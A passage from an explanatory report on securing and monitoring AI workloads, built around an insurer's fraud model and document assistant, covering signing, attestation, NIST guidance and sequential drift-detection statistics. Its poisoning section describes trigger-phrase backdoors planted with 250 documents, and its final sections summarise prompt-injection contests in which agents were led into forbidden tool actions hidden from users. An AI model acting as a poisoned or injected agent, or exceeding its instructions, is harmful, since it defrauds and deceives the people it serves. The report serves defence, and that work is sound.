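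File logs will not show every theft, because an attacker can steal from a model without touching its file. The attacker sends the model huge numbers of queries and uses the answers to build a close copy (model extraction) or to infer facts about its training data (model inversion). Operators can defend against both attacks by limiting how fast each customer can send queries and monitoring the queries for unusual patterns. Attackers may also want only the hardware, since the specialised processors that run AI models can mine cryptocurrency. A sudden rise in computing costs therefore deserves a security check as well as a financial review.

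### File formats and signatures

Safetensors, a newer format for model files, holds only weights and descriptive data, so it cannot carry the hidden code that some older formats can. An organisation can remove most of that risk by refusing models in the older formats. Using Safetensors does not make a model's behaviour safe, and the file can still come from an impostor.

Digital signatures deal with impostors and with changes in transit. They work as follows:

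1. The developer runs the model file through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string, the fingerprint in the insurer's inventory. Altering a single weight produces a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same one. Large models come in several files, so the developer makes a list of all their hashes.
2. The developer uses a private key, known to nobody else, to compute a signature from the hash or the list.
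3. The developer publishes the files, the signature and a certificate that connects the matching public key to the developer's name.
4. The operator downloads the files and computes the hashes again.
5. The operator uses the public key to check the signature against the new hashes. If even one bit of a file has changed, the check fails.
6. The operator confirms that the name on the certificate is the expected developer and that the version is an approved one.

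The last step is easy to forget, but it is necessary because anyone can produce a valid signature in their own name. A developer's signature on last year's model also remains valid after someone finds a serious fault in it.

Developers must also keep the private key secret for years, which is difficult. Grzelak and colleagues recommend Sigstore, a signing service that Google helped develop and that has a library for AI models. Sigstore can issue a certificate that is tied to the developer's existing account and lasts only minutes, and it can record the signature in a public log. There is then no long-lived key to steal, and developers who monitor the log can notice a signature that nobody on their team made.

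For models that run on a customer's device, Grzelak and colleagues advise checking the model file at installation, at every update and ideally each time the device starts the model. The insurer could do the same on its servers, since hashing even a large file takes a few minutes at most.

### Hardware attestation

A signature check has a weakness. The computer that loads the model also performs the check, and an attacker who controls that computer can make it report success whatever the file contains. Hardware attestation moves the evidence into a chip that the computer's ordinary software cannot overwrite. Designs differ, but a typical one has these steps:

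1. As the machine starts, each piece of software hashes the next piece before running it, and the chip stores the result. Software can add to this record but cannot erase it without restarting the machine.
2. The program that serves the model hashes the model file and adds that hash to the record.
3. The organisation that wants proof sends the chip a random number.
4. The chip signs the record and the random number together, with a private key that never leaves it.
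5. The organisation checks the signature against a certificate from the chip's manufacturer. The random number shows that the answer is new and not a recording from before an attack.
6. The organisation compares the hashes with its list of approved software and models. If they match, it releases the key that decrypts the model or the customer data.

Attestation is most useful on rented machines. The insurer could refuse to send medical letters to the supplier's cloud until a chip there confirmed that approved software was running. But the supplier has to offer attestation, and the insurer has to trust the chip's manufacturer. The attestation record describes what the machine loaded, so the record may not change if an attacker later exploits a flaw in an approved program.

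### An intact file can hold a poisoned model

Signing and attestation prove that a model is the one its developer approved, but not that the developer was right to approve it. In data poisoning, an attacker adds harmful examples to the training data, and the model learns from them. The developer, unaware of this, then hashes and signs the model. Every later integrity check passes because the file has not changed since it was signed.

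An attacker may need surprisingly few poisoned documents to compromise a language model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) reports experiments on models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, trained from scratch on data containing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The attack succeeded if the trained model wrote gibberish after the trigger and behaved normally otherwise. A hundred documents did not work reliably, but 250 were enough at every size, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the training text.

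Extra clean data gave almost no protection against this attack, although people had often assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make larger datasets safer. The experiment is limited because its largest model was far smaller than today's leading ones, producing gibberish is a simpler goal than, say, approving certain payments, and a real attacker must first get the documents past the developer's filters.

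Inspecting a sample of the data is unlikely to reveal so few poisoned documents. If 250 documents in a dataset of 250 million are poisoned, a reviewer who reads 10,000 at random has about a 1% chance of seeing one. Ordinary tests of the finished model will probably miss the fault too, because they do not contain the trigger.

The main defence is to know where the data came from. Grzelak and colleagues recommend keeping tamper-evident provenance records that describe each dataset's source and contents, and noting how far the organisation trusts each source. If investigators later find a poisoned document, they can use the records to trace what other data came from the same source and which models were trained on it.

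Even with complete provenance records, attackers could manipulate a model through authentic, correctly labelled training data. If the insurer retrains its fraud model each year on recent claims, a group of fraudsters could submit hundreds of small, valid claims through one garage. Staff would correctly mark them as genuine, and the model would learn that claims from that garage are safe, just before the fraudsters submit large false ones.

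### Where the two practices differ

Cybersecurity assurance and AI assurance share most of these tools, but they differ in how failures appear and how a team can respond.

| | Conventional software | AI workload |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of failure | A component that breaks a rule, such as a database open to the public | Often a rate, such as wrong approvals rising from 3% to 10% |
| Repeatability | The same input and settings usually reproduce the fault | The same input may produce the fault only sometimes |
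| What counts as a vulnerability | A flaw in code or settings that an engineer can locate | Also a tendency of the model, which may have no location anyone can point to |
| What a patch does | Removes the flaw | Often makes the fault rarer, and may change other behaviour |
| What a passed test proves | The tested case works until the code or its environment changes | The fault is probably rare, for this version and for similar inputs |
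| Who can fix the fault | The owner of the code | The model's supplier, the owner of the data or the operator, depending on the cause |
| Role of an attacker | Somebody usually has to exploit the flaw before it does harm | Harm can occur with no attacker at all |

Conventional software and AI workloads differ in degree. Conventional programs also have faults that appear only when two events coincide, and AI workloads contain plenty of ordinary code that belongs in the middle column.

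The difference in patches probably matters most in daily work. Suppose that the insurer's assistant pays 4% of the duplicate invoices it receives. Engineers add a warning to its instructions, and the rate falls to 0.5%. If they also program the payment system to reject any invoice number it has already paid, no exact duplicate gets paid, whatever the model outputs. This check doesn't catch invoices that a fraudster has renumbered, so preventing those payments still depends on the model. Engineers need to measure the warning's effect again after every change of model, but they can check the payment rule with an ordinary software test.

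Some faults cannot be repaired. In the preliminary NIST draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) warn that certain weaknesses are inherent to a model or its training data. An operator who rents such a model can only limit what it is able to do or stop using it.

Responsibility for repairs is also unsettled. More than 400 people attended a NIST workshop on AI incidents in May 2026, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists how to divide duties among developers, deployers and users as a subject for future work. The workshop's definition of an incident included harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions, as well as attacks. A security team that adopts this wider definition will receive reports of incidents with no intruder, so its usual first task, finding out who got in, will not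 apply to them.

### Why validity has no full counterpart

Validity corresponds to none of cybersecurity's three traditional goals of confidentiality, integrity and availability, although the last two come close.

Integrity means protecting data and software from improper change. If an intruder edits an insurer's fraud model and makes its scores wrong, an integrity check will catch the edit because it compares the file with an earlier copy. The check won't catch errors that arise when conditions change but the file doesn't, such as bad scores after the insurer begins to cover electric cars.

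Availability means that authorised people can use a service when they need it, which is part of what NIST means by reliable. Monitoring software will detect if the fraud model stops responding, but the service will still look fully available if the surrounding code records a score of zero whenever the model fails to return one. Every claim affected by the fault then goes through as if the model had rated it harmless.

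In software companies, developers and testers usually check whether a product suits its purpose, and they do most of this work before launch. The security team rarely takes part and has no set of correct answers to compare outputs with. NIST's draft security guidance for AI, by Megas and colleagues, also covers only cybersecurity.

The insurer therefore needs its claims staff, who can say whether a payment was right, as well as its security analysts. Each group makes the other's work easier. If staff begin to disagree with the assistant on the same day that its version name changes in the inventory, investigators can check the new version first. If no version or setting has changed, they can examine the claims instead.

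### How much of AI security is ordinary security?

Many practitioners believe that AI security is mostly ordinary security. NIST describes its older Risk Management Framework as technology neutral and says it "can be applied to any type of information system without modification". Victoria Pillitteri, who manages NIST's security engineering and risk management group, told a conference in May 2026 that the agency's AI guidance is "not a rip and replace" (*NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines*, Washington Technology, 2026). She described the task as adding to the technology and staff organisations already have.

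An attacker who can steal a password or exploit an outdated software library doesn't need to manipulate the model. The strongest limits on an AI agent also come from ordinary engineering. Grzelak and colleagues recommend running agents in a sandbox, a closed environment that restricts which files and systems a program can reach, and they trust those restrictions more than any filter on the model's output. These restrictions hold however badly the model behaves. Tests of a model's behaviour are also worthless if an attacker can replace the model file afterwards.

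People who call for new methods argue that models differ from other software. Megas and colleagues describe the weaknesses of AI systems as more dependent on context than those of other computer systems, less predictable, and harder to find, verify and diagnose. A scanner cannot look them up in a list of known vulnerabilities, passing a few tests does not rule them out, and a poisoned model can pass every integrity check. On this view, a security team that only adds models to its list of assets will not understand the system, even if its records are complete.

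The two sides disagree mainly about how much harm a team can prevent from outside the model, and less about the facts. A team can prevent a great deal of harm from the insurer's payment tool, because a firm limit in the payment system caps each loss. But no permission or sandbox will stop a medical summary from revealing a claimant's cancer, because the summary goes through an approved channel to an authorised reader. The same limit applies to the fraud score, because its only output is a judgement and the harm comes from that judgement being wrong.

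An organisation with little money should still begin with ordinary controls, which are cheap, well understood and necessary for everything else. It should spend on new methods in proportion to the decisions it lets the model make. A company whose model only drafts letters for staff to rewrite may need very few new methods.

### NIST's profile and control overlays

In late 2026, NIST was still preparing two sets of guidance for organisations that want to extend an existing security programme to AI.

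The first, the Cyber AI Profile, applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The preliminary draft by Megas and colleagues covers protecting AI systems, using AI in defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. It assumes that the reader already has a security programme. Participants discussed the draft at a workshop in January 2026, and *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) lists among the themes the need for consistent AI terms and for more specific guidance based on risk. NIST had planned a fuller public draft for 2026, and in May Pillitteri expected it that summer. The project's page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, still has the status "Reviewing Comments".

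The second set is more detailed. NIST's Special Publication 800-53 is a catalogue of hundreds of controls, and an overlay is a selection of them adapted to a particular use. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists planned overlays for five uses: generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI development. The project was called COSAiS until 20 October 2026, when NIST renamed it to comply with the executive order on the term "super intelligence". On that date, the newest document on the project's page was an outline of the predictive AI overlay from January. NIST (2026) had intended to publish a full draft of that overlay by the end of June and to finish the series in 2027.

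The outline takes two examples, a model that predicts when machines will need repair and a model that screens job applicants. It works through 11 controls, including these:

| Control | What the outline adds for predictive AI |
|---|---|
| Least privilege | Separate identities for training systems, running models and monitoring agents, each with access only to the data and computers it needs |
| Baseline configuration | Model designs, machine learning libraries and data pipelines join the list of approved settings |
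| Impact analysis | Before a change, staff consider its effect on the model's behaviour, because a small change of settings can cause bias, drift or errors |
| Vulnerability scanning | Scans at deployment and after significant changes to the model or its data pipeline, as well as at regular intervals |
| Quality metrics | A model that misses the organisation's own targets does not go into use |
| Protection against data theft | Tests of whether an attacker could plant data that helps to extract more from the model |
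| Real-time monitoring | Automatic detection of attempts to poison, mislead or extract information from the model |

Five of the 11 controls are already in the set that NIST recommends for any moderate-risk system, and the outline assumes that the organisation has implemented the whole set. The other six are additions. The overlap partly supports the ordinary-security view, but a control can keep its name while requiring new work. For example, "impact analysis" used to mean checking whether an update would open a security hole. An analyst now also has to predict whether the update will make a model less accurate, which takes different skills and usually an experiment.

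The outline comes closest to addressing validity in its entries on impact analysis and quality metrics, and it lets each organisation set the targets. It also sets no fixed interval for repeated scans. It lists almost 50 further candidate controls by name only, including provenance, software integrity checks, and differential privacy, a mathematical limit on what a computation can reveal about any one person.

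The job-screening example is the closest match to the insurer's fraud model, since both assess material that the public submits and learn from later outcomes. The document assistant falls outside the outline and would need the overlays for generative AI and for agents. NIST intends organisations to combine overlays in this way.

The outline also links each control to numbered attacks in NIST's 2025 catalogue of attacks on AI. The draft of the next edition, open for comment until 18 December 2026, concentrates on agents and has a new index for attacks on them. An organisation that copies the attack numbers into its own records should note which edition they came from.

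## Setting baselines, test schedules and alarm thresholds

NIST's outline for predictive AI lets each organisation set its own targets, which practitioners find hard. "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how," one participant said at Rao and colleagues' workshops. Others asked how to establish a baseline, and how far results should move from it before somebody steps in. It is best to settle these questions before the results arrive, because people who set a threshold afterwards can choose one that makes their system look healthy.

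### Measures that start from harms

A sensible way to begin is to list the ways in which the workload could hurt people or lose money. For each harm, the operator picks a measure that would change if the harm became more common, and names one person who receives the result and has the power to act on it. The insurer's list might begin like this:

| Possible harm | Measure | Owner | What the owner can do |
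|---|---|---|---|
| The insurer pays money it does not owe | Share of sampled approvals that staff reverse | Head of claims | Suspend automatic payments |
| A claims handler relies on a summary that omits an important fact | Share of sampled summaries with such an omission | Claims quality manager | Make handlers read the originals |
| An honest customer faces a fraud investigation | Share of investigated claims that turn out to be genuine | Head of fraud | Raise the cut-off score |
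| A summary reveals a diagnosis that the reader does not need | Share of test letters whose summary includes it | Privacy officer | Stop summaries of medical letters |

An average over all cases can hide a harm that affects only a few of them. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) simulated a mild decline in quality on a single topic. A monitor that pooled all the topics never detected the decline, even with reliable scores for 30% of the answers, while separate monitors for each topic detected it with the same number of scores. The insurer might therefore track motor, home and travel claims separately, although each extra measure could cause more false alarms.

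NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) announces a draft method for designing assessments of this kind. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The method has four stages, named here as in Marks (2026), *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*. An organisation states what it wants to learn (articulate and organize), designs tests to match (define and construct), runs them (apply and measure), and works out which conclusions the results justify (synthesize and interrogate). Marks, a consultant on technology risk, points out that the draft has no standard list of tests for every system to pass. NIST's *Outline*, an earlier proposal for a testing standard, was similarly cautious and left specific methods to an appendix because they are so diverse and some are immature.

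The TEVV-Athlon draft is therefore useful mainly for choosing measures. Neither NIST's announcement nor Marks's account gives a test interval or an alarm threshold. NIST took comments until 6 October 2026, so the final version may differ.

### Dividing the work

Another open question at the workshops was who should do the monitoring. An AI workload often involves a company that supplies the model, a team that builds an application around it, and an organisation that deploys the application. Each has information that the others lack.

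| Party | What it can see | What it should do |
|---|---|---|
| Model supplier | Training data, model versions and misuse across many customers | Test each version, and announce changes and withdrawal dates |
| Application builder | Prompts, tools, code and logs | Test the whole application after every change, and make its actions traceable |
| Deployer | Real cases, outcomes and complaints | Decide how much error is tolerable, check real decisions, and stop the service if necessary |

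The insurer both built and deployed its assistant, so its engineers and its claims department share the last two roles. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that developers do not learn how people use their models unless a deployer tells them. Deployers may have no legal right to share logs that contain personal data.

A contract can close part of this gap. The insurer could ask its supplier for 30 days' notice of any change to the model, a chance to test the new version first, and a named contact for incidents. In return, the insurer could report failures using invented claims that reproduce them. It should still run its own checks rather than rely on the supplier's test results. As Marks notes, a supplier's impressive benchmark scores can be poor evidence about a particular customer's use.

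### When to test

Some checks should run on every request, so they need to be fast and use little compute. They are most useful where they can prevent harm. The payment system can compare each approval with the limit, and the scoring software can reject a missing fraud score instead of recording it as zero. Checks that use another AI model to look for suspicious text use more compute and make mistakes, so their precision (the share of flags that are correct) matters too.

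Scheduled tests are meant to detect unannounced changes. Each night the insurer can run the same invented claims through the assistant, so that results are comparable from one night to the next. Each day staff can also check a random sample of real summaries to see whether the invented claims still resemble the assistant's actual work.

A test should run straight after any known change, such as a new model version, an edit to the instructions, an additional tool or a new type of insurance, and after any serious complaint. Where possible, a new version should be tested before customers use it.

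The interval between scheduled tests depends on what they cost and what a fault costs. If every check finds any fault present, the cheapest interval is:

best interval in days = √(2 × cost of a check ÷ (faults per day × loss per day from a fault))

With the figures assumed earlier for the assistant ($2,000 a check, two faults a year and $10,000 a day in losses), the best interval is about 8.5 days. A rough estimate of the fault rate is good enough to start with, because the formula takes a square root. If faults were four times as common as expected, the best interval would only halve.

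Operators can also vary the amount of testing. In Li's design, a cheap AI judge scores every answer and a more expensive one scores a sample, which grows as evidence of a fault accumulates. In simulations, this design detected a decline on a single topic at 21% to 28% of the cost of using the expensive judge on every answer, but it took longer.

### A baseline is an estimate

When the insurer accepted its assistant, staff disagreed with 6 of 200 approvals, or 3%. The 95% confidence interval for the true disagreement rate runs from about 1.1% to 6.4%. If the true rate was 5% all along, a monitor that treats 3% as exact will eventually report a decline that never happened.

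Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, deal with this by comparing later results with the upper end of the baseline's confidence interval. This prevents false alarms but makes the monitor slower to detect a real decline. A larger baseline sample shortens this delay. In one of their simulations, 1,000 labelled cases left a margin of about 2.5 percentage points.

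The baseline should also record the model version, test cases and mix of inputs used to produce it, and who or what judged the answers. Recording the judge matters because a supplier's update can make an AI judge stricter, which lowers the scores even though the workload is no worse.

Li's solution is a fixed set of examples that people have already graded. At regular intervals, the current judge grades one of them again. The workload doesn't affect these examples, so if the judge's grades move away from the human ones, the judge must have changed. When Li replaced one version of a Gemini judge with another, the method correctly identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs. When Li gave the judge stricter instructions, the method was right in 110 of 120 runs on one dataset and in all 240 on another. If the workload and the judge seem to change at about the same time, Li's rule attributes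 the change to the judge. The team then has to repair the judge and examine the workload again.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose that a tester runs the assistant n times and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, and the runs are independent, the chance of such a clean result is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate reasonably compatible with the result. Unless n is very small, the answer is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

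After 300 clean runs, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 1%, which still allows up to 10,000 mistakes in a million documents. The tester needs 3,000 clean runs to support a claim of "at most 0.1%". One failure in 300 runs raises the bound to 1.6%.

The rule requires independent runs that represent real use. Running 30 invoices ten times each does not give 300 independent results, because the assistant may handle all 30 well and still fail on a kind of invoice the tester never included.

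An attacker deliberately violates the second requirement. Suppose one invoice layout in a million makes the assistant approve a false claim. A random test of 300 invoices will almost certainly miss it, and the tester will correctly report a failure rate below 1% for ordinary invoices. An attacker who discovers that layout can use it every time. Even an attack that works 1% of the time is dangerous if the attacker can repeat it, since 300 attempts give about a 95% chance of at least one success. A report should therefore never use the 3/n rule to bound the success rate of attacks.

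### The cost of looking repeatedly

A conventional test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of raising an alarm when nothing is wrong. This is tolerable for a single test, but a team that tests fresh data every day should expect about 18 false alarms a year (365 × 0.05). The chance of at least one false alarm passes 50% after 14 days.

Repeatedly checking an accumulating set of results has the same problem, although the successive tests overlap. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated yes-or-no results with a constant rate of 60% and applied a standard method designed to be wrong 10% of the time. The method met that target when they checked once, but its error rate soon exceeded 10% when they recalculated as results came in.

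Li found the same fault in a common way of monitoring AI judges, which applies a 5% significance test to a rolling window of recent results each time a new result arrives. This method raised false alarms on 75% of data streams in which nothing changed. In streams that did contain a change, 16 of its 60 detections came before the change.

One remedy is to divide the 5% significance level among all the planned tests, which would give each daily test in a year a level of about 0.014%. This limits false alarms but makes real faults harder to detect, and the team has to decide in advance how many tests it will run.

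### A test that stays valid at every look

Sequential tests avoid this trade-off by accumulating evidence in a single running score. Suppose that the insurer will tolerate important omissions in 2% of the assistant's summaries and fears a rise to 4%. Staff check 40 randomly chosen summaries each working day and update the score after each one:

1. Start the score at 1.
2. If the summary has an omission, multiply the score by 2, because an omission is twice as likely at a 4% failure rate as at 2%.
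3. If the summary is good, multiply the score by 0.98, because a good summary is slightly less likely at 4%. (The exact factor is 0.96 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.9796.)
4. Raise an alarm if the score reaches 20.

If 5 of the first 20 summaries had omissions, the score would pass 20 and staff would raise the alarm on the first day.

The false alarm guarantee comes from a result that the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939. At a true failure rate of 2%, the average multiplier is 0.02 × 2 + 0.98 × (0.96 ÷ 0.98), which is exactly 1. The score behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. At a lower failure rate, the average multiplier is less than 1 and the game is unfavourable. Ville's inequality applies to any such score that starts at 1 and cannot become negative:

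probability that the score ever reaches c ≤ 1/c

To see why, imagine 1,000 gamblers who each start with $1 in a fair game and stop if they reach $20. On average, they will still have $1,000 between them. If more than 50 of them typically reached $20, those winners alone would have more than $1,000, which is impossible because nobody's money can fall below zero. So each gambler has at most a 5% chance of reaching $20, however long they play. Likewise, the insurer has at most a 5% chance of ever getting a false alarm from this score, no matter how often staff check it. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) notes that this family of tests allows checks after each prediction, at the end of a shift or after an unusual event.

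A correct alarm requires the logarithm of the score to rise from 0 to about 3.0. At a true failure rate of 4%, it rises by an average of 0.04 × ln 2 + 0.96 × ln 0.9796, or about 0.0079 per summary. Dividing 3.0 by 0.0079 gives roughly 380 summaries, or about two working weeks, but the true average is nearer 410 because the score usually overshoots 20 at the last omission. A conventional test, run only once, needs about 450 summaries for an 80% chance of detecting the same change.

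Other failure rates give very different delays:

| True failure rate | Approximate time to an alarm |
|---|---|
| 2% or less | Usually no alarm (at most a 5% chance) |
| 3% | 3,800 summaries |
| 4% | 380 summaries |
| 8% | 80 summaries |

Below about 2.9%, the score tends to shrink and may never trigger an alarm. The owner should therefore set the feared rate at the smallest increase they would act on. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) derives a similar relationship for a wider class of measures, in which larger increases in error lead to faster detection.

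This simple version is much slower to detect a fault that appears late. After 1,000 summaries at the tolerated 2% failure rate, the score will typically have fallen to about 0.002. If the rate then rises to 4%, the alarm will take about 1,200 more summaries instead of 380. Engineers can fix this by resetting the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1. This changes the guarantee, because a monitor that keeps restarting will eventually raise a false alarm. An alarm level of c now ensures an average of at least c results between false alarms. With a level of 10,000, the insurer would wait an average of at least 250 working days for a false alarm, and at most about 1,200 summaries to detect a rise to 4%.

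Watching several measures also requires higher alarm levels. For ten scores without restarts, raising each level from 20 to 200 keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5%. The average delay less than doubles, from about 380 summaries to 670.

The guarantee also depends on each sampled result having at most a 2% chance of failure, whatever the earlier results were. If staff check a batch of near-identical letters from one hospital, a single weakness can cause many omissions in a row and trigger a false alarm about the whole service. Choosing summaries at random from the whole day makes this less likely.

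The same kind of test can monitor a single task while a language model is still working on it. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) summarises one such method, E-valuator. A second program scores the model's work after each step, and E-valuator compares how likely those scores are in tasks that fail and in tasks that succeed. Unlike the insurer's two rates, these likelihoods must be estimated from a sample of past tasks, which weakens the guarantee.

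### Harmful and harmless changes

The two-rate score suits results that either pass or fail. Many errors come in sizes, such as the difference between a predicted repair cost and the real one, and the operator seldom knows how those errors are distributed. Podkopaev and Ramdas designed a test for this situation that ignores changes in the data unless they make the model substantially worse:

1. Choose a measure of error with a fixed maximum, and a tolerance, such as five percentage points.
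2. Estimate the error on labelled data from before launch, and take the upper end of its confidence interval.
3. After launch, calculate a lower confidence limit for the current error each time correct answers arrive. The limit has to stay valid however often the operator looks.
4. Raise an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper end of the baseline plus the tolerance.

In one experiment, researchers trained a model to read handwritten digits and then gave it distorted images, with a tolerance of ten percentage points. Only moving the digits off-centre consistently raised an alarm, although to a person this was arguably the mildest distortion. In another experiment, they added fog to photographs, and only the heaviest fog consistently did enough harm to raise an alarm. These results are a good argument for measuring error directly instead of guessing it from how different the inputs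 look.

The method needs correct answers, though they can arrive late, and it assumes that the cases are independent. If the data keep changing, it tests the average error since monitoring began, so a long period of low error can hide a recent rise. For example, 10,000 results with 2% errors followed by 1,000 with 10% errors give an overall error rate of only 2.7%. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) offers a later method for the same problem when correct answers are scarce, and that method also controls false alarms.

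*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) aimed to detect changes faster and help explain them. Its method ranks the model's error on each new case among its errors on a reference sample. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely. The method bets that some ranks will be more common than others, and its score grows when the bets succeed. Ville's inequality again limits false alarms.

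A second score uses only the inputs. If it detects a change, the method gives more weight to reference cases that resemble the new inputs, so that a mild change causes no alarm. If the main score alone still raises an alarm, that suggests concept drift. Alarms from both scores suggest that the inputs have changed too much for reweighting to help, as might happen when the insurer begins to cover electric cars.

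Prinster and colleagues compared the two approaches on three public datasets, repeating each experiment 200 times with the permitted chance of a false alarm set at 1%:

| Prediction task | Average delay, Prinster and colleagues | Average delay, Podkopaev and Ramdas |
|---|---|---|
| Medical expenses | 116 cases | 537 cases |
| Bicycle hire | 190 cases | 603 cases |
| Superconductor properties | 173 cases | 803 cases |

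The newer method was more than three times as fast on all three tasks. The gap was much smaller between versions that allow occasional false alarms, with delays of 156 and 154 cases on bicycle hire. The comparison is slightly uneven because Podkopaev and Ramdas's method is designed specifically to detect an increase in error, while the newer one can respond to any unexplained change in the pattern of errors. Operators have reason to prefer the newer method for speed and diagnosis, or the older one if they want alarms only for a stated loss of accuracy.

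The newer method also needs correct answers, and its guarantee holds only if the reweighting is accurate. Prinster and colleagues later found that their general theorem lacked a necessary assumption, that future data may depend on which cases came before but not on their order. They corrected the theorem and report that the error did not affect their experiments, which used neural networks on tables and images. They leave language models and agents to future work.

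### How good monitoring plans fail

A common mistake is to compare each month only with the one before. If the error rate starts at 3% and rises by 0.2 percentage points a month, it will reach 7.8% after two years without ever triggering an alarm set for a monthly increase of one point. A gradual decline can also go unnoticed if each repaired version becomes the new baseline and is slightly worse than the last. An operator can detect this by permanently keeping the results of the first accepted version and comparing every later version with them.

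A permanent baseline can also become unsuitable. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) cites work suggesting that fixed baselines may be inadequate when agents learn or receive inputs that adapt to them. The insurer might need a new baseline after it adds travel insurance. The owner should then record who approved the replacement and why, and keep the old baseline for comparison.

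Test cases can also leak into training. If the insurer sends the same invented claims to its supplier every night, and the supplier trains on customers' data, the next model may have learned the expected answers. The insurer's own engineers can also cause a leak by copying failed test cases into the assistant's instructions as worked examples. In both cases the score improves more than the service does. NIST (2026) runs an AI testing programme that keeps its data in a closed environment to reduce this risk. The insurer can keep some cases away from its engineers, forbid the supplier to train on its data, and write new cases regularly. If the assistant does much better on old cases than on new ones of similar difficulty, a leak is a likely explanation.

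A team shouldn't change a threshold just because the alarms are annoying, but if too many are false, it can reasonably require stronger evidence. In the summary example, raising the alarm level from 20 to 400 cuts the maximum chance of a false alarm from 5% to 0.25%, and doubles the delay at a true 4% failure rate to about 760 summaries. Raising the tolerated rate from 2% to 3% and the feared rate from 4% to 6% also reduces alarms, but at a true 4% the score would then tend to shrink, and the alarm would probably never sound. Because that change in effect accepts a failure rate twice the one originally tolerated, it should need approval from the person accountable for harm from these failures. The decision should not be made by someone who benefits from fewer alarms, such as a manager whose bonus depends on how quickly the insurer pays claims.

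## Monitoring for attacks and unauthorised actions

A monitor for attacks has to examine every request, or at least every action that could do serious damage, because random samples reveal almost nothing about attackers. Its builders need to know what traces an attack leaves.

### Attacks and their traces

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's draft taxonomy of 9 November (Hamin and colleagues, 2026), classifies attacks on AI by the type of learning method, the stage of the system's life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The stage matters because a monitor on a running service can detect only the later effects of attacks made before launch, such as data poisoning. The attacker's capabilities determine where to look for evidence. A claimant who can only send documents leaves traces in those documents, while a customer with direct access to the model leaves them in the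 query log.

Five kinds of attack concern a running workload most:

| Attack | What the attacker does | Possible traces at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Adjusts an input until the model misjudges it | Several nearly identical claims, the last of which scores just below the cut-off |
| Prompt injection | Places instructions in text the model reads | Text that addresses the assistant instead of the staff |
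| Model extraction | Builds a copy of the model from its answers to mass queries | Very many queries, spread evenly over the possible inputs |
| Resource exhaustion | Sends inputs that use as much computing power as possible | A jump in processing time or cost per request |
| Misuse of an agent's tools | Gets the agent to use a permitted tool for a harmful purpose | An unusual payee, amount or order of actions |

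Resource exhaustion is the easiest to notice, since it slows the service and raises the bill. Evasion can be almost invisible. A fraudster who guesses the right details at the first attempt submits one ordinary-looking claim, and only an investigation would expose it. Tool misuse is hard to recognise because the payment system records a fraudulent approval the same way as a legitimate one, so an analyst has to compare the payment with what staff asked the assistant to do. That comparison can also expose an agent that exceeds its instructions without being attacked.

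### How often attacks on agents succeed

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest run by the security company Gray Swan from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Participants competed for $171,800 in prizes by trying to make AI agents break their rules. Each scenario gave the agent simulated tools and a policy, and gave the attacker a harmful goal, such as getting a medical assistant to open another patient's records. Participants did not know which model they were attacking. They could argue with the agent directly or hide instructions in material it would read (indirect prompt injection). An AI judge assessed the results, and human experts settled difficult appeals.

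Gray Swan later held a second contest with a stricter definition of success, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). An attack generally counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. Ordinary code usually checked the action, and an AI judge scored the answer.

| | Zou and colleagues | Dziemian and colleagues |
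|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | About 272,000 |
| Successes | More than 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Type of attack | Direct and indirect | Indirect only |

Every model failed at least once in both contests. A little over 3% of all attempts succeeded each time, but the models, scenarios and definition of success had all changed, so the similar rates do not mean that security stayed the same.

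In the first contest, direct attacks succeeded in 5.7% of sessions and indirect attacks in 27.1%. For forbidden actions, the rates were 4.2% and 36.8%. These rates are probably so much higher than 3% because a session could contain several attempts. The indirect rates are the relevant ones for the insurer, because its assistant mostly reads documents from strangers.

Zou and colleagues then selected 4,700 attacks that had worked and ran them on 19 models, including some that had not been in the contest. A single attempt made the model break the rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model. After ten attempts, the figure approached 100% for most models. Larger and more capable models were not consistently safer. These rates are for an attacker who starts with a collection of proven attacks, and a beginner would do worse.

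In the second contest, the share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both models now have successors, so the ranking is out of date. The attackers could read the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper limit for attacks that get only one turn.

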